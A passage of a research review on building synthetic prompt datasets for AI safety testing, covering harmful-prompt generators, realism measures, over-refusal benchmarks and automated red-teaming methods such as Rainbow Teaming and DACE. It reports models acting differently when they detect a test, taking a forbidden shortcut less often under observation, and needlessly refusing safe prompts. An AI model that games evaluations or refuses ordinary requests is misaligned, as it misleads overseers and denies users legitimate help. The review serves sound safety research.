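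To measure quality, the researchers trained a small classifier on data that included the generated text, then tested it on 2,500 examples for each type of harm. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged texts that were really harmful with the share of harmful texts that the classifier caught. The table gives results for Mistral tuned on a mixture of hateful, sexual and violent text. A pass, or epoch, is one run through the training data.

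| Source of the generated text | Hate | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompted | 0.608 | 0.534 | 0.700 | 0.560 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.628 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.583 |
| Mistral, tuned for 1 pass | 0.586 | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.593 |
| Mistral, tuned for 3 passes | 0.626 | 0.835 | 0.706 | 0.577 |
| Mistral, tuned for 5 passes | 0.672 | 0.835 | 0.713 | 0.541 |
| Mistral, tuned for 5 passes with GPT examples added | 0.667 | 0.802 | 0.702 | 0.788 |

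Tuning helped greatly with sexual content, modestly with hate and hardly at all with violence. GPT-4's score for sexual content is doubtful, because it is identical to the score for hate and another table gives 0.591. The tuned model does far better on sexual content whichever figure is right.

The mix of training data also mattered. When the researchers tuned Mistral on hate speech alone, its F1 for hate was between 0.540 and 0.590 after one to five passes, below both untuned Mistral and GPT-4. So training on examples of the task can make a generator worse at it. An appendix gives a second set of F1 scores for hate, all around 0.2, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

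The mixture contained no self-harm dataset, and the self-harm score fell with each additional round of tuning, ending below that of untuned Mistral. The model seems to have become worse at self-harm as it specialised in the harms it was trained on. Adding harmful examples written by an aligned GPT model raised the score from 0.541 to 0.788, the largest improvement from one row to the next in the table, while scores in the other three columns fell slightly. The new examples may have included self-harm, which would explain the improvement.

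*ToxiLab* concludes that fine-tuning made the text more varied and more subtle. It reports that prompted open models wrote blunt, formulaic statements, and that even the best of them fell short of GPT-4 in variety and nuance. GPT-4 is itself an aligned model, so its better result is some evidence against the view that safety training makes a model's harmful text dull. However, the paper's tables don't measure variety or subtlety in the tuned model's output, and the classifier scores are indirect evidence at best.

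The duplication figures cover only prompted text. In all ten runs, the harmful texts contained more duplicates (1.6% to 13.4%) than the harmless ones (1.1% to 4.8%). This could be because the harmful texts all had to be about one subject while the harmless ones could be about anything else, which is a simpler possible explanation than safety training.

Fine-tuning also produced repetitive text. The paper warns of duplicates and overfitting in later passes, where a model memorises its training examples. It describes outputs that repeated a single sentence, identical phrases across outputs, and strings of random characters. The scores support this warning less clearly than the text suggests. Only the self-harm scores declined steadily, while those for sexual content and violence were at least as good after five passes as after three. Some of the original training remained even after thousands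 of harmful examples. One output from a tuned model expressed a wish to insult the reader and then explained that it had to remain polite.

### How far prompting alone can go

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its 80% refusal rate is a poor guide to current models. *Baszta* and *ExpGuard* got newer GPT models to write harmful prompts with few refusals or after a change of instructions. Careful instructions now seem able to prevent refusals often, at least for prompts that contain no dangerous detail.

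S-Eval gave its generators very little guidance. Its sample instruction is one sentence, followed by a definition, some background facts or an older prompt. Later projects give much more guidance and check the results more thoroughly.

*SSP-Bench* gives its generator feedback as well as source material. Three small models answer each round of new prompts, and the generator uses the results to adjust the difficulty of the next round. After eight rounds and several checks, the safety part had 4,656 prompts, from which the researchers selected 1,768. The safe-response rates of 14 models on the selected prompts ranged from 51.7% to 99.4%, a spread of 47.7 points, compared with about 14 points for the same models on an older collection of tests.

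Some of that spread comes from the selection, which favoured prompts that models disagreed about. But even with prompts chosen at random, 85% of pairs of models had scores more than one point apart, compared with 94% for the selected set. Two people also labelled 200 of the final prompts, and both agreed with the original label on 93.5% of them. Most disagreements were over whether a prompt was unsafe or borderline.

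*SSP-Bench* doesn't name its generator or report how often it refused, so readers can't calculate a yield. The project is evidence about aligned models only if the generator was aligned rather than uncensored. In that case, it is strong evidence that prompting can be enough without removing refusals.

Its results also show how much a safety score depends on the judge. One guard model rated 42% of GPT-4o's responses safe and another rated 93% safe, though the two ranked the target models in nearly the same order. The nine-point difference between S-Eval's tuned and untuned generators is small compared with that gap, but Yuan and colleagues used one judge for all three generators, so their comparison should be more reliable than the scores themselves.

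*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, reduces the problem of refusals by using many models to generate examples. The project trains guard models to protect AI agents, which can run code and use other software as well as write text. Its researchers defined 185 kinds of threat and sent every definition to 74 open models. For each threat, a model wrote risky examples and paired each one with a harmless example in similar words. A second model labelled every example independently, and the researchers discarded any example on which the two models disagreed. A larger model later repeated the check.

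Having 74 generators helps because one model may write what another refuses. But their refusals are far from independent, because many of the 74 are versions of Qwen and different companies train their models to avoid much the same subjects. If refusals were independent and each model refused 80% of requests, all 74 would refuse the same request only about once in 15 million. In practice, the threats that most need examples may be the ones that nearly all models refuse. *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that not every generator produced valid examples for every threat, but doesn't say which threats had gaps. The researchers limited how much any one generator could contribute in the second round of writing, so no single model's style dominates.

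The finished guard models did well on other groups' tests. The largest reached an F1 of 0.91 on prompts adapted from five public datasets, and at least 0.94 on tests from the project's own pipeline. But the project covers threats such as malicious code and stolen passwords, and leaves out violence, drugs and sexual content, where refusals may be more common. The project also defines risky prompts more loosely than S-Eval does. It counts any request that expresses a harmful intention, even if what it asks for is impossible or absurd, while S-Eval filters prompts by the responses they draw. The same batch of prompts could therefore have a high yield in one project and a low yield in the other.

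Another option is to keep people as the main writers of prompts. For *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), a family of guard models from IBM, the researchers took human-written prompts from an existing Anthropic dataset and had three language models answer them. Three people labelled each of 7,000 pairs of prompt and response. The researchers also used an early version of the guard model to find further examples on which it was least certain, and people labelled 1,000 of those. They added generated data for cases the human dataset barely covered, such as disguised attacks. Using human-written prompts avoids most of the refusal problem, but a dataset from 2022 can't contain harms that appeared later.

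Results in *SingGuard-NSFA* may also indicate where refusals still matter. The 74 models wrote both harmful user requests and harmful AI agent responses. In the round where they worked from definitions alone, about 1,400 risky requests per threat remained after translation and filtering, but only about 870 risky responses. This could be because aligned models are more willing to write a harmful question than the harmful answer, but stricter filtering or shorter lists from the generators could also explain the difference.

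## What makes a generated prompt realistic, and how realism is measured

A generator can have a high yield and still write prompts that no user would send. This matters because developers use test results to predict how a model will behave with real users. "Realistic" can mean at least four things, and a prompt may be realistic in one sense but not another.

### Four senses of realism

Realistic wording means that the prompt reads as if a user typed it. "Please provide a comprehensive, step-by-step explanation of how one might remove red wine from a cotton tablecloth" is about a common problem, but its wording is unrealistic. A real user is more likely to type "red wine on tablecloth help".

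A prompt has realistic intent if somebody could plausibly want what it asks for. The prompt "whats the best way to iron 400 left socks before a 6am flight" has the spelling and tone of a real message, but it is hard to imagine anyone needing the answer.

Realistic frequency is a property of a whole dataset. A collection of 1,000 questions from real cooks isn't realistic if they are all about soufflés. Frequencies also affect any average taken over the dataset. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 2% of prompts about fraud and 20% of prompts about weapons. Its average is 11% on a dataset with equal numbers of each, but if real users ask about fraud 19 times as often as about weapons, its average in real use is 2.9%.

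Finally, a prompt can be realistic in that the target model does not recognise it as a test. A real user's question about sourdough is not realistic in this sense if the model saw it in a well-known test set during training. The model may also recognise a test from text that no user wrote, such as an invented company name in the instructions around the prompt.

### Ratings, collections and classifiers

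The simplest way to measure realism is to ask people whether a prompt looks real. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, two annotators reviewed questions written by an uncensored model and discarded those that repeated one another, made no sense or seemed unrealistic, including one that belonged in science fiction. The researchers kept 50 of the 100 questions in each category, but they don't say how many of the rest were unrealistic and how many were repeats.

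People are good at catching absurd intents like that one. But most raters have never seen what fraudsters type, so they can only compare a prompt with what they imagine, and one that sounds like a film villain may seem convincing. They also judge one prompt at a time, so they won't notice that a dataset has too many prompts about one crime. The target model may also detect that a prompt is artificial even when raters find it realistic.

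Collections of prompts from real users give a firmer standard. A researcher can compare generated prompts with ToxicChat or with WildChat, a much larger collection, on length, vocabulary and subject. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) used WildChat to train models that imitate users. It started with 478,498 English conversations between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries, and removing near-duplicates eliminated about a fifth of them. Real traffic is repetitive, so a safety dataset without duplicates is less realistic in that respect.

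Each collection describes the users of particular services at a particular time. ChatGPT conversations are a poor guide to what people ask a bank's chatbot, and people with something to hide may avoid any service that publishes its logs.

A more exact comparison uses perplexity, which measures how well a generator predicts text that real users wrote. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. For a real prompt of N tokens,

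perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token the user actually wrote. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Perplexity shows whether a generator could have written the real prompts, but it barely changes if the generator also writes nonsense. If half of a generator's output turns into gibberish, the probability of every real prompt falls by half, but the perplexity of a 50-token prompt rises by only 1.4% (a factor of 2^(1/50)).

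A classifier trained to tell real prompts from generated ones would easily catch the gibberish. The researcher mixes equal numbers of real and generated prompts, trains the classifier on part of the mixture and tests it on the rest. Guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 50% means that the classifier can't tell them apart. A single pattern in the generated prompts is enough to raise the accuracy. If 60% of the generated prompts begin with "please" and only 10% of the real ones do, a classifier that uses only this difference will correctly label 60% of the generated prompts and 90% of the real ones, for an accuracy of 75%.

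The test needs equal numbers of real and generated prompts, because if nine in ten are generated, a classifier can reach 90% accuracy by calling everything generated. It also needs many prompts, because guessing on only 200 will usually score anywhere from about 43% to 57%.

Even a properly run test can mislead. An accuracy of 50% may only mean that the classifier is too weak to find a difference that a better one would. A high accuracy may come from something trivial, such as a full stop at the end of every generated prompt. A generator that copied real prompts word for word would pass the test but be useless. And the target model may be able to tell generated prompts from real ones even when the classifier can't.

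### Rewriting real posts

Researchers can also check whether target models respond to generated text as they do to real text. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* did this with the 4chan posts that uncensored models had rewritten, using the 184 of 200 that stayed harmful. Nine target models received the originals and the rewrites as material for nine harmless tasks, such as translating or summarising. The researchers counted how many tasks led to a harmful response.

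Every model gave a similar average number of harmful responses to real and rewritten posts. Vicuna had the widest gap, with 4.10 harmful responses per real post and 4.01 per rewritten one. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.27 and 3.20. The paper reports no significant differences and concludes that generated data was suitable for its experiments.

This is decent evidence that an uncensored model can reword harmful text without changing how other models handle it. It is much weaker evidence about invented prompts. The target models were processing the posts, not answering them as requests, and the comparison left out the 16 rewrites that the moderation service no longer flagged, which were the most likely to get a different response.

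Rewriting is also much easier than inventing, because the original author has already supplied the subject, motive and details, and the rewriter only has to change the wording. If a researcher picks the posts at random, each subject and motive will appear about as often in the rewritten set as in the real posts. Someone who rewords a real complaint about a late parcel will probably produce a believable complaint. To invent 1,000 such complaints, they would have to know what goes wrong with parcels, how often it happens and what annoys people enough to write in. The paper lists as a limitation that real requests may differ from its constructed ones in tone, length, framing and intent.

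### Training a generator to fool a discriminator

Researchers can also compare real and generated prompts as part of the generation process. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) did this in *Fence* for two tools at the bank JPMorgan Chase. One, a search engine for financial reports, needed a guard model against prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a system's instructions. The other, a chatbot for cash management questions, needed a guard model to catch off-topic queries. The bank's logs had many harmless queries, but examples of queries to block were scarce, so the researchers generated them.

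A generator writes unsafe queries from a definition of what the guard model should block and a sample of real harmless queries. A second model, the discriminator, receives one real and one generated query, labels which is which and gives its reasons. The system summarises which features gave generated queries away and which fooled the discriminator. An optimizer then rewrites the generator's instructions to reduce the features that gave queries away and increase those that fooled the discriminator. The cycle repeats until the optimizer has few improvements left to make or reaches a fixed limit. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, but here only the instructions change.

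To see whether this helped, the researchers trained a small guard model on the generated queries together with real harmless ones, then tested it only on real, human-labelled queries. They compared it with a guard model trained on queries the generator wrote in a single pass. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries, so the rarer unsafe queries count as much as the safe ones. The first row of the table shows the score for a guard model that calls every query safe.

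| Guard model | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy | Injection: macro F1 | Injection: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything safe | 0.44 | 77% | 0.45 | 80% |
| Trained on single-pass queries | 0.45 | 73% | 0.86 | 92% |
| Trained on Fence's queries | 0.66 | 76% | 0.92 | 95% |

For off-topic queries, training on single-pass data was hardly better than labeling everything safe, and Fence's data clearly improved the results. For prompt injection, single-pass data already worked well, and the gain from Fence's data was smaller. The off-topic test contained only 46 unsafe queries, so the exact size of the off-topic gain is uncertain.

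It is also unclear how much of the gain came from realism. Lakara and colleagues don't report how often the discriminator was right before or after the cycles, so readers can't tell whether the generated queries became hard to distinguish from real ones. The rewritten instructions may have helped just by making the queries more varied or more difficult.

All the project's real queries were harmless and all its generated ones were adversarial, a problem that affects any such comparison in safety work. The researchers instructed the discriminator to consider only language and style, but when they let the system revise those instructions too, it gradually turned them into instructions for spotting harmful content. The researchers therefore kept them fixed.

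A classifier trained to distinguish harmless real prompts from harmful generated ones could reach nearly 100% accuracy by recognising harm, so its score would not measure realism. A generator trained to get its prompts classified as real would then learn to write harmless ones. A fair comparison needs real prompts that are also harmful, which researchers lack.

### When model-written text is the real thing

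In *Backprompting*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) wanted data that resembled a chatbot's answers in a working product, rather than users' prompts. They were building a detector for health advice in a model's output, but the public datasets for this task mostly contain text written by people.

The researchers took passages from those datasets and asked a model what question each passage might answer. They then asked the model each question and kept the new answers. To label the answers, they grouped similar texts, and a person labelled only the most central text in each group. In spot checks, 87.5% to 100% of the resulting labels were correct, depending on the dataset.

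The finished detector reached 85.3% accuracy on a separate test of health advice, compared with 81.6% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. Realistic data explains little of this result. With ordinary training, accuracy was 82.1% on generated data alone, 81.3% on real data alone, and 80.6% on both together. The improvement came from training in two stages, first mostly on irrelevant and existing text, then on generated text derived from examples of advice. When Cheng and colleagues used the generated data in the opposite order, accuracy fell to 81.3%.

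Language models are well suited to writing a dataset of responses, because they also write the responses in real use. But a model's writing style makes a dataset of user prompts less realistic. *Backprompting* generates questions as an intermediate step, but nobody checked whether they resembled questions from real users.

### Does a model that never refuses write like a user?

There is no obvious reason why removing a model's refusals should change its writing style. The first Dolphin models and the generators behind SALAD-Bench and S-Eval all got their style from chat models. S-Eval's generator was also trained on experts' prompts, which must have changed its style somewhat, but experts in content review may not write like the people whose messages they review.

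The best evidence on style comes from Naous and colleagues, who compared assistants told to act as users with models trained for that role. They trained Llama base models to write the next user message in WildChat conversations, given a short description of what the user wanted. The prompted assistants got detailed instructions to write briefly, spread information over several messages and make occasional typing mistakes.

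The researchers ran 2,000 opening messages from each model through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, and averaged its estimates of how likely it was that a person had written them. They also measured how much the opening messages differed in vocabulary. To test whether a model stayed in the role of the user, they had it ask a chatbot a multiple-choice question. The chatbot replied that it didn't know and asked the user to answer. If the model then gave an answer, it had gone back to acting as an assistant.

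| Who writes the user's messages | Rated human-written | Difference in vocabulary | Stayed in role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 3% | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0% | 66% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B assistant, prompted | 0% | 81% | 63% |
| UserLM-8b, trained on user messages | 80% | 95% | 94% |
| Real users | 90% | 94% | not measured |

The instructions made almost no difference to the detector's results. But Pangram's makers trained it to recognise text written by AI assistants. Its 80% for UserLM-8b may be partly because it had no training on text from this kind of model, and a classifier trained on UserLM's own output might do much better. The sample also left out messages under 50 tokens, such as "red wine on tablecloth help".

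Another test measured how often the simulated user kept to its original request when the chatbot avoided the question and offered to help with something else. UserLM-8b did so 95% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. A real fraudster would not drop a question because the chatbot suggested a different topic, so a simulated one that does will make the target model look safer than it is. A newer model with a detailed persona, like the one in Anthropic's multi-turn tests, may well do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

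The choice of simulated user also affected how well a chatbot performed. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on coding and maths problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers attribute the drop to more realistic conversations. That probably explains some of it, but UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in each problem, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands of its own. Real users also leave things out and change their minds, but without a comparison on the same problems, it isn't clear that they do so this much.

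A base model has never learned an assistant's habits, but it still needs further training to write like a user. Given a description of the user's goal, the Llama 3 8B base model had a perplexity of 48.1 on WildChat's user messages (lower is better), while its assistant version scored 21.4 and UserLM-8b scored 4.3. But when the researchers trained both Llama versions to imitate users, the base model did better, so assistant training does seem to have a lasting effect on how a model writes.

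UserLM-8b is uncensored in a sense, because its makers never trained it to refuse. They warn that it may produce toxic language more readily than an assistant would, but they didn't test it on harmful requests. Its perplexity was higher, at 7.4, on a second collection of real conversations, so a model that imitates one group of users well may not imitate another as well. People who ask for help with crime may differ even more from the average ChatGPT user.

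Tuning a generator on harmful examples could even make its prompts less realistic. If the examples are blunt commands, the model may learn to write prompts that state the user's bad intentions. Real users may leave these out, as when someone who wants a day off asks how to word a sick note without mentioning that they feel well. Prompts that admit harmful intent would also be easy for a target model to refuse.

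There is little direct evidence for this. The unrealistic questions that annotators discarded came from an uncensored model, but the study doesn't trace them to that model's training data. *ToxiLab* found blunt, formulaic text in models that had only been prompted. Yuan and colleagues gave their generator some examples with a disguised purpose, but didn't test it without them. A direct test would tune two copies of one model on the same harms, one with blunt commands and the other with real users' wording, and ask people to pick out each copy's prompts from a mixture with real ones. The mixture needs real prompts because many real users may be blunt too.

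### When the target model recognises the test

A target model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would with a real user. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment using a task in which Anthropic's models often take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. A developer who used a recognisable version of this test would conclude that Fable 5.2 rarely cheats. The results in the post are described as very tentative, and this one concerns a single task.

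Models can also look worse when they recognize a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was widest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in opposite directions for true and false purposes. This suggests that a prompt can distort results by hinting at the wrong purpose, even if the model would have suspected a test anyway.

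Such suspicion is now common. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, says that in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

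The 96% figure is easy to overinterpret, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and behave as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a stricter figure from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how the choices changed, so nobody outside the company can correct the results for the effect.

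A high rate of suspicion also doesn't prove that the tests are unrealistic, because the model may flag real conversations as possible tests just as often. To measure realism in this sense, a developer would have to mix real conversations in with the tests and compare how often the model flags each. If it flagged 96% of the tests and 95% of the real conversations, it could hardly tell them apart, but if it flagged only 5% of the real ones, it could usually distinguish them.

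Better wording can only partly prevent a model from recognizing a test. Much of the evidence that models recognize tests comes from agents on long tasks, where the model also sees invented files, tools and warnings, any of which may reveal the test. A single harmful question contains fewer clues, and a model that would refuse it in real use will probably refuse it in a test too. The risk is greater with disguised prompts and long conversations, where the model has to work out what the user wants and can answer differently if it guesses that it is being tested.

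## What counts as coverage of edge cases, and how generators lose it

Researchers often call a safety dataset "diverse" when they mean that it covers many harms, but a dataset can have either property without the other.

### Coverage and diversity

Coverage is the share of a stated list that a dataset includes. The list contains the harms, situations and phrasings that matter, often in combination. For example, 12 harms and 10 phrasings make 120 combinations, and a dataset with at least one prompt for 60 of them has 50% coverage. Diversity is how much the prompts differ from one another, and it can be measured without a list.

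Suppose a library wants to test its chatbot on four topics (loans, fines, lost cards and room bookings) and three kinds of visitor (adults, children and tourists). Each pairing of a topic with a visitor is a cell, so there are 12 cells. One tester writes 12 prompts, all about adults' fines. The prompts are diverse, and two of them, "why do I owe £3" and "the late fee on my account looks wrong", have no words in common. But the dataset covers only one cell in 12, or 8%. Another tester starts with "How does a child pay a fine?" and changes only the visitor and the topic. This dataset covers all 12 cells, but "How does a tourist pay a fine?" differs from the first prompt by only one word in seven.

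Neither dataset is a good test. The first omits most of what the library cares about, and the second won't reveal a chatbot that fails when people word their requests differently. Even 100% coverage may mean little, because a short list is easy to cover and one prompt is enough to fill a cell. If a chatbot gives a bad answer to one in ten prompts of a certain kind, a test with a single prompt of that kind will miss the problem nine times out of ten.

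### Rare harms and borderline prompts

Edge cases include rare harms, which few users ask about, and borderline prompts, which look harmful but are not. If a dataset leaves these out, testers can miss dangerous failures on the rare harms and needless refusals of the borderline prompts.

*XSTest* (2023) is the standard early test for needless refusals. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" The paper attributes refusals of these prompts to oversensitivity to particular words. One Llama model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, claiming that the question was not meaningful. People wrote the prompts by hand, but a fixed set of that size goes out of date. Within a year or so, Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of them properly.

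To get far more prompts for *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with relatively weak safety training, because they expected aligned models such as GPT-4 to refuse. Mixtral first wrote 2,000 openly harmful prompts, or seeds, for each of ten categories, 20 at a time because asking for 50 at once produced repetition. It then rewrote each seed as five prompts that were meant to look harmful but be safe to answer. The early rewrites used shortcuts, such as moving the crime into a film or adding the word "legal", so the researchers ruled those out and supplied five good examples.

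Three models from different companies then judged each rewrite by majority vote. If they called a prompt harmful, a model without safety moderation answered it, and the prompt still went into the dataset if the judges found the answer safe. This produced 80,000 borderline prompts, and Claude 2.1 refused 73% of them.

Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewrites were harmful before judging, 1.8% of the accepted ones would be. That is about 1,400 of the 80,000, and they say the true figure is lower. The errors matter more in their hard subset, about 1,000 prompts that several of the largest or newest models refused. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so choosing prompts by refusal also tends to pick out harmful prompts mislabelled as safe. A model that correctly refuses one of these loses marks.

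Borderline prompts are safe by definition, so writing them probably doesn't require an uncensored generator. In *OR-Bench*, only the seeds had to be harmful, and Cui and colleagues note that existing datasets could have supplied them. An aligned model might refuse to work from a harmful seed, but one did write borderline prompts for *The Safety Operator*. The case for removing refusals is much stronger for rare harms, where the prompt has to ask for something dangerous.

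### What diversity scores miss

Researchers most often measure diversity with Self-BLEU. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the words and short word sequences two texts share. Self-BLEU compares each prompt in a dataset with the others in this way and averages the results, so a lower score means less repetition. Because it only compares wording, random words would score very well, and 100 thorough rewordings of one request can also score well, for much the same reason that paraphrases survive S-Eval's duplicate filter. The library's template prompts would score badly even though they cover the whole list.

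Mean embedding distance compares meaning instead, by converting each prompt to an embedding and averaging the distance between every pair. The usual distance measure is 0 for texts with the same meaning and about 1 for unrelated ones. Prompts that fall into a few clusters can still have a high average. For example, a set with ten copies each of ten unrelated requests has 4,950 pairs. The 450 pairs of identical requests have a distance of 0 and the other 4,500 have a distance of about 1, so the mean is about 0.91.

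That is close to the best scores in *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a study of generated online abuse. The study's own dataset scored 0.920, and the eight older datasets used for comparison ranged from 0.599 to 0.932. These datasets surely contain more than ten different comments, but you couldn't tell that from the score alone.

Lee and colleagues also measured hull area. They used t-SNE to place the embeddings on a flat map, then measured the area a rubber band would enclose if stretched around all the points. Only the outermost points affect the result, so four odd prompts at the corners of a square give the same area as 10,000 prompts spread evenly across it. t-SNE is also designed to keep similar texts close together but doesn't preserve long distances, so the size of a gap on the map means little. Their dataset had the largest hull area of the nine, at 152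 against 135 for the next, but only the third-largest mean distance.

None of these scores can show whether a harm is missing from the prompts. A researcher needs a list of harms to check this, and someone has to decide which entry each prompt belongs to.

### How optimising for success narrows the output

Perez and colleagues measured how the variety of prompts changes as a generator learns to write more effective ones. They used Gopher, a large DeepMind model, to write questions meant to make a chatbot built from Gopher say something offensive.

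They started by having the generator continue the line "List of questions to ask someone:". Of the 500,000 questions it produced, 18,444 drew offensive replies. Next they added some of these questions to the prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. They also fine-tuned the generator on the successful questions (supervised tuning). Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to write questions that earn high rewards, with the reward based on how offensive the reply is. To limit the loss of variety, they added a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. The last column of the table gives the share of three-word sequences that were unique.

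| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Unique sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Prompt with examples | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
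| Paid human attackers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The generator had learned to keep asking what someone would do if they were invisible, because that question tends to get an offensive reply.

A reward based only on success encourages a generator to repeat its most successful question. If three questions succeed 60%, 40% and 20% of the time, a generator that uses them equally succeeds 40% of the time, while one that asks only the first succeeds 60% of the time. Variety doesn't increase the reward unless the researcher adds a bonus for it or a penalty for losing it.

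The generator here was a base model with no refusals to remove, so refusal training can't explain why its output was narrow. An uncensored generator rewarded for success would have the same problem. Fine-tuning can also make a generator repeat itself without any reward for success, as happened in *ToxiLab*'s later training passes.

However, a generator can become more successful with little loss of variety. When Perez and colleagues repeated the prompting experiments with a much smaller version of Gopher, strongly favouring successful examples raised the rate of offensive replies from 4.3% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU barely changed, from 32.5 to 33.7. But the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, about the same as for the human attackers. The simplest method in the table is also the most varied, and despite its low success rate it found more than 18,000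 failures.

### Rewarding empty cells

If a generator keeps repeating one successful attack, a researcher can reward it for writing kinds of prompt it has rarely or never tried. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) did this with a grid of ten kinds of risk by ten styles of attack, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells.

At each step, the system picks an existing prompt at random, then picks a different cell, favouring cells whose prompts work badly. A version of Llama 2 70B rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, changing first the risk and then the style. If the result is too similar to the original, the system discards it. Otherwise, the target model answers both the new prompt and the one already in the cell, and a judge keeps whichever drew the more harmful response. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B.

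The search did better when it could start from prompts in other cells than when it wrote every prompt from scratch or only reworked a prompt within its own cell. A prompt that works for one crime may need only small changes to work for another.

But that can also fill a grid with near-copies. Without the similarity filter, success rose from 92% to 99%, and Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 (here on a scale from 0 to 1). The search had reused its best prompts in many cells. Coverage figures can't show this, because the system puts each prompt in the cell it requested and no classifier checks that the prompt belongs there. The Llama Guard results are a partial check, because they count a success only if the response falls under the intended risk. Success by this measure was also high, at 95% for Llama 2-chat 7B, but the measure doesn't test whether the prompt uses the intended attack style.

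Samvelyan and colleagues then used 1,200 of their prompts to train the target model to refuse. On 300 other prompts from the same method, attack success fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the whole search again on the newly trained model, attack success reached 39%, so a developer who had run only the first test would have wrongly thought the problem solved. The 300 test prompts were similar to the training prompts, whereas a new search could find attacks that the training had missed.

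*RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the original method for keeping only one prompt per cell, which limits diversity.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, build the grid into the generator's training. Their generator and target model take turns training against each other. In such systems, the generator tends to settle on a few successful kinds of attack, and the target model learns to resist only those, a problem the researchers call strategy collapse. Earlier researchers tried rewarding new wording, but a generator can earn that reward by rephrasing the same attack.

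*DACE* therefore rewards the generator for filling sparse cells in a grid of 12 risks and 10 styles. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly prompts are spread over the cells:

reward = (rise in entropy from adding this prompt) ÷ (largest rise that any one prompt could cause)

Negative values count as zero. Suppose that three cells hold 8, 3 and 1 prompts. Adding a prompt to the emptiest cell gives the largest possible rise, so the reward is 1. The reward is 0.34 for the middle cell and zero for the fullest. Dividing by the largest possible rise keeps the reward from shrinking towards zero as the collection grows. If the attack fails, the generator gets half of this reward.

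The table compares *DACE* with MAGIC, an earlier system of the same type. The second row gives the number of equally full cells that would have the reported entropy.

| | MAGIC, late in training | DACE, late in training | DACE's final collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 120 cells | 46% | 88% | 100% |
| Equivalent number of equally full cells | 29 | 32 | 74 |
| Mean embedding similarity (lower is more varied) | 0.331 | 0.326 | 0.276 |
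| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.500 | 0.434 | 0.348 |

Late in training, *DACE*'s generator reached 106 cells and MAGIC's reached 55, yet their embedding scores were almost the same, so an embedding measure alone would have missed the difference. The difference looks smaller in the second row, though, because most of *DACE*'s prompts were still in relatively few cells, and many of the extra cells must have held very few prompts. Also, *DACE*'s generator labels the risk and style of its own prompts, while Yu and colleagues had to label MAGIC's afterwards.

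Broader attacks also kept working for longer. On four models that neither generator had trained against, MAGIC's average success fell from 44% to 14% between steps 150 and 300, while *DACE*'s rose from 63% to 68%. This suggests that losing variety eventually lowers success too, although the two systems differ in more than the reward for coverage.

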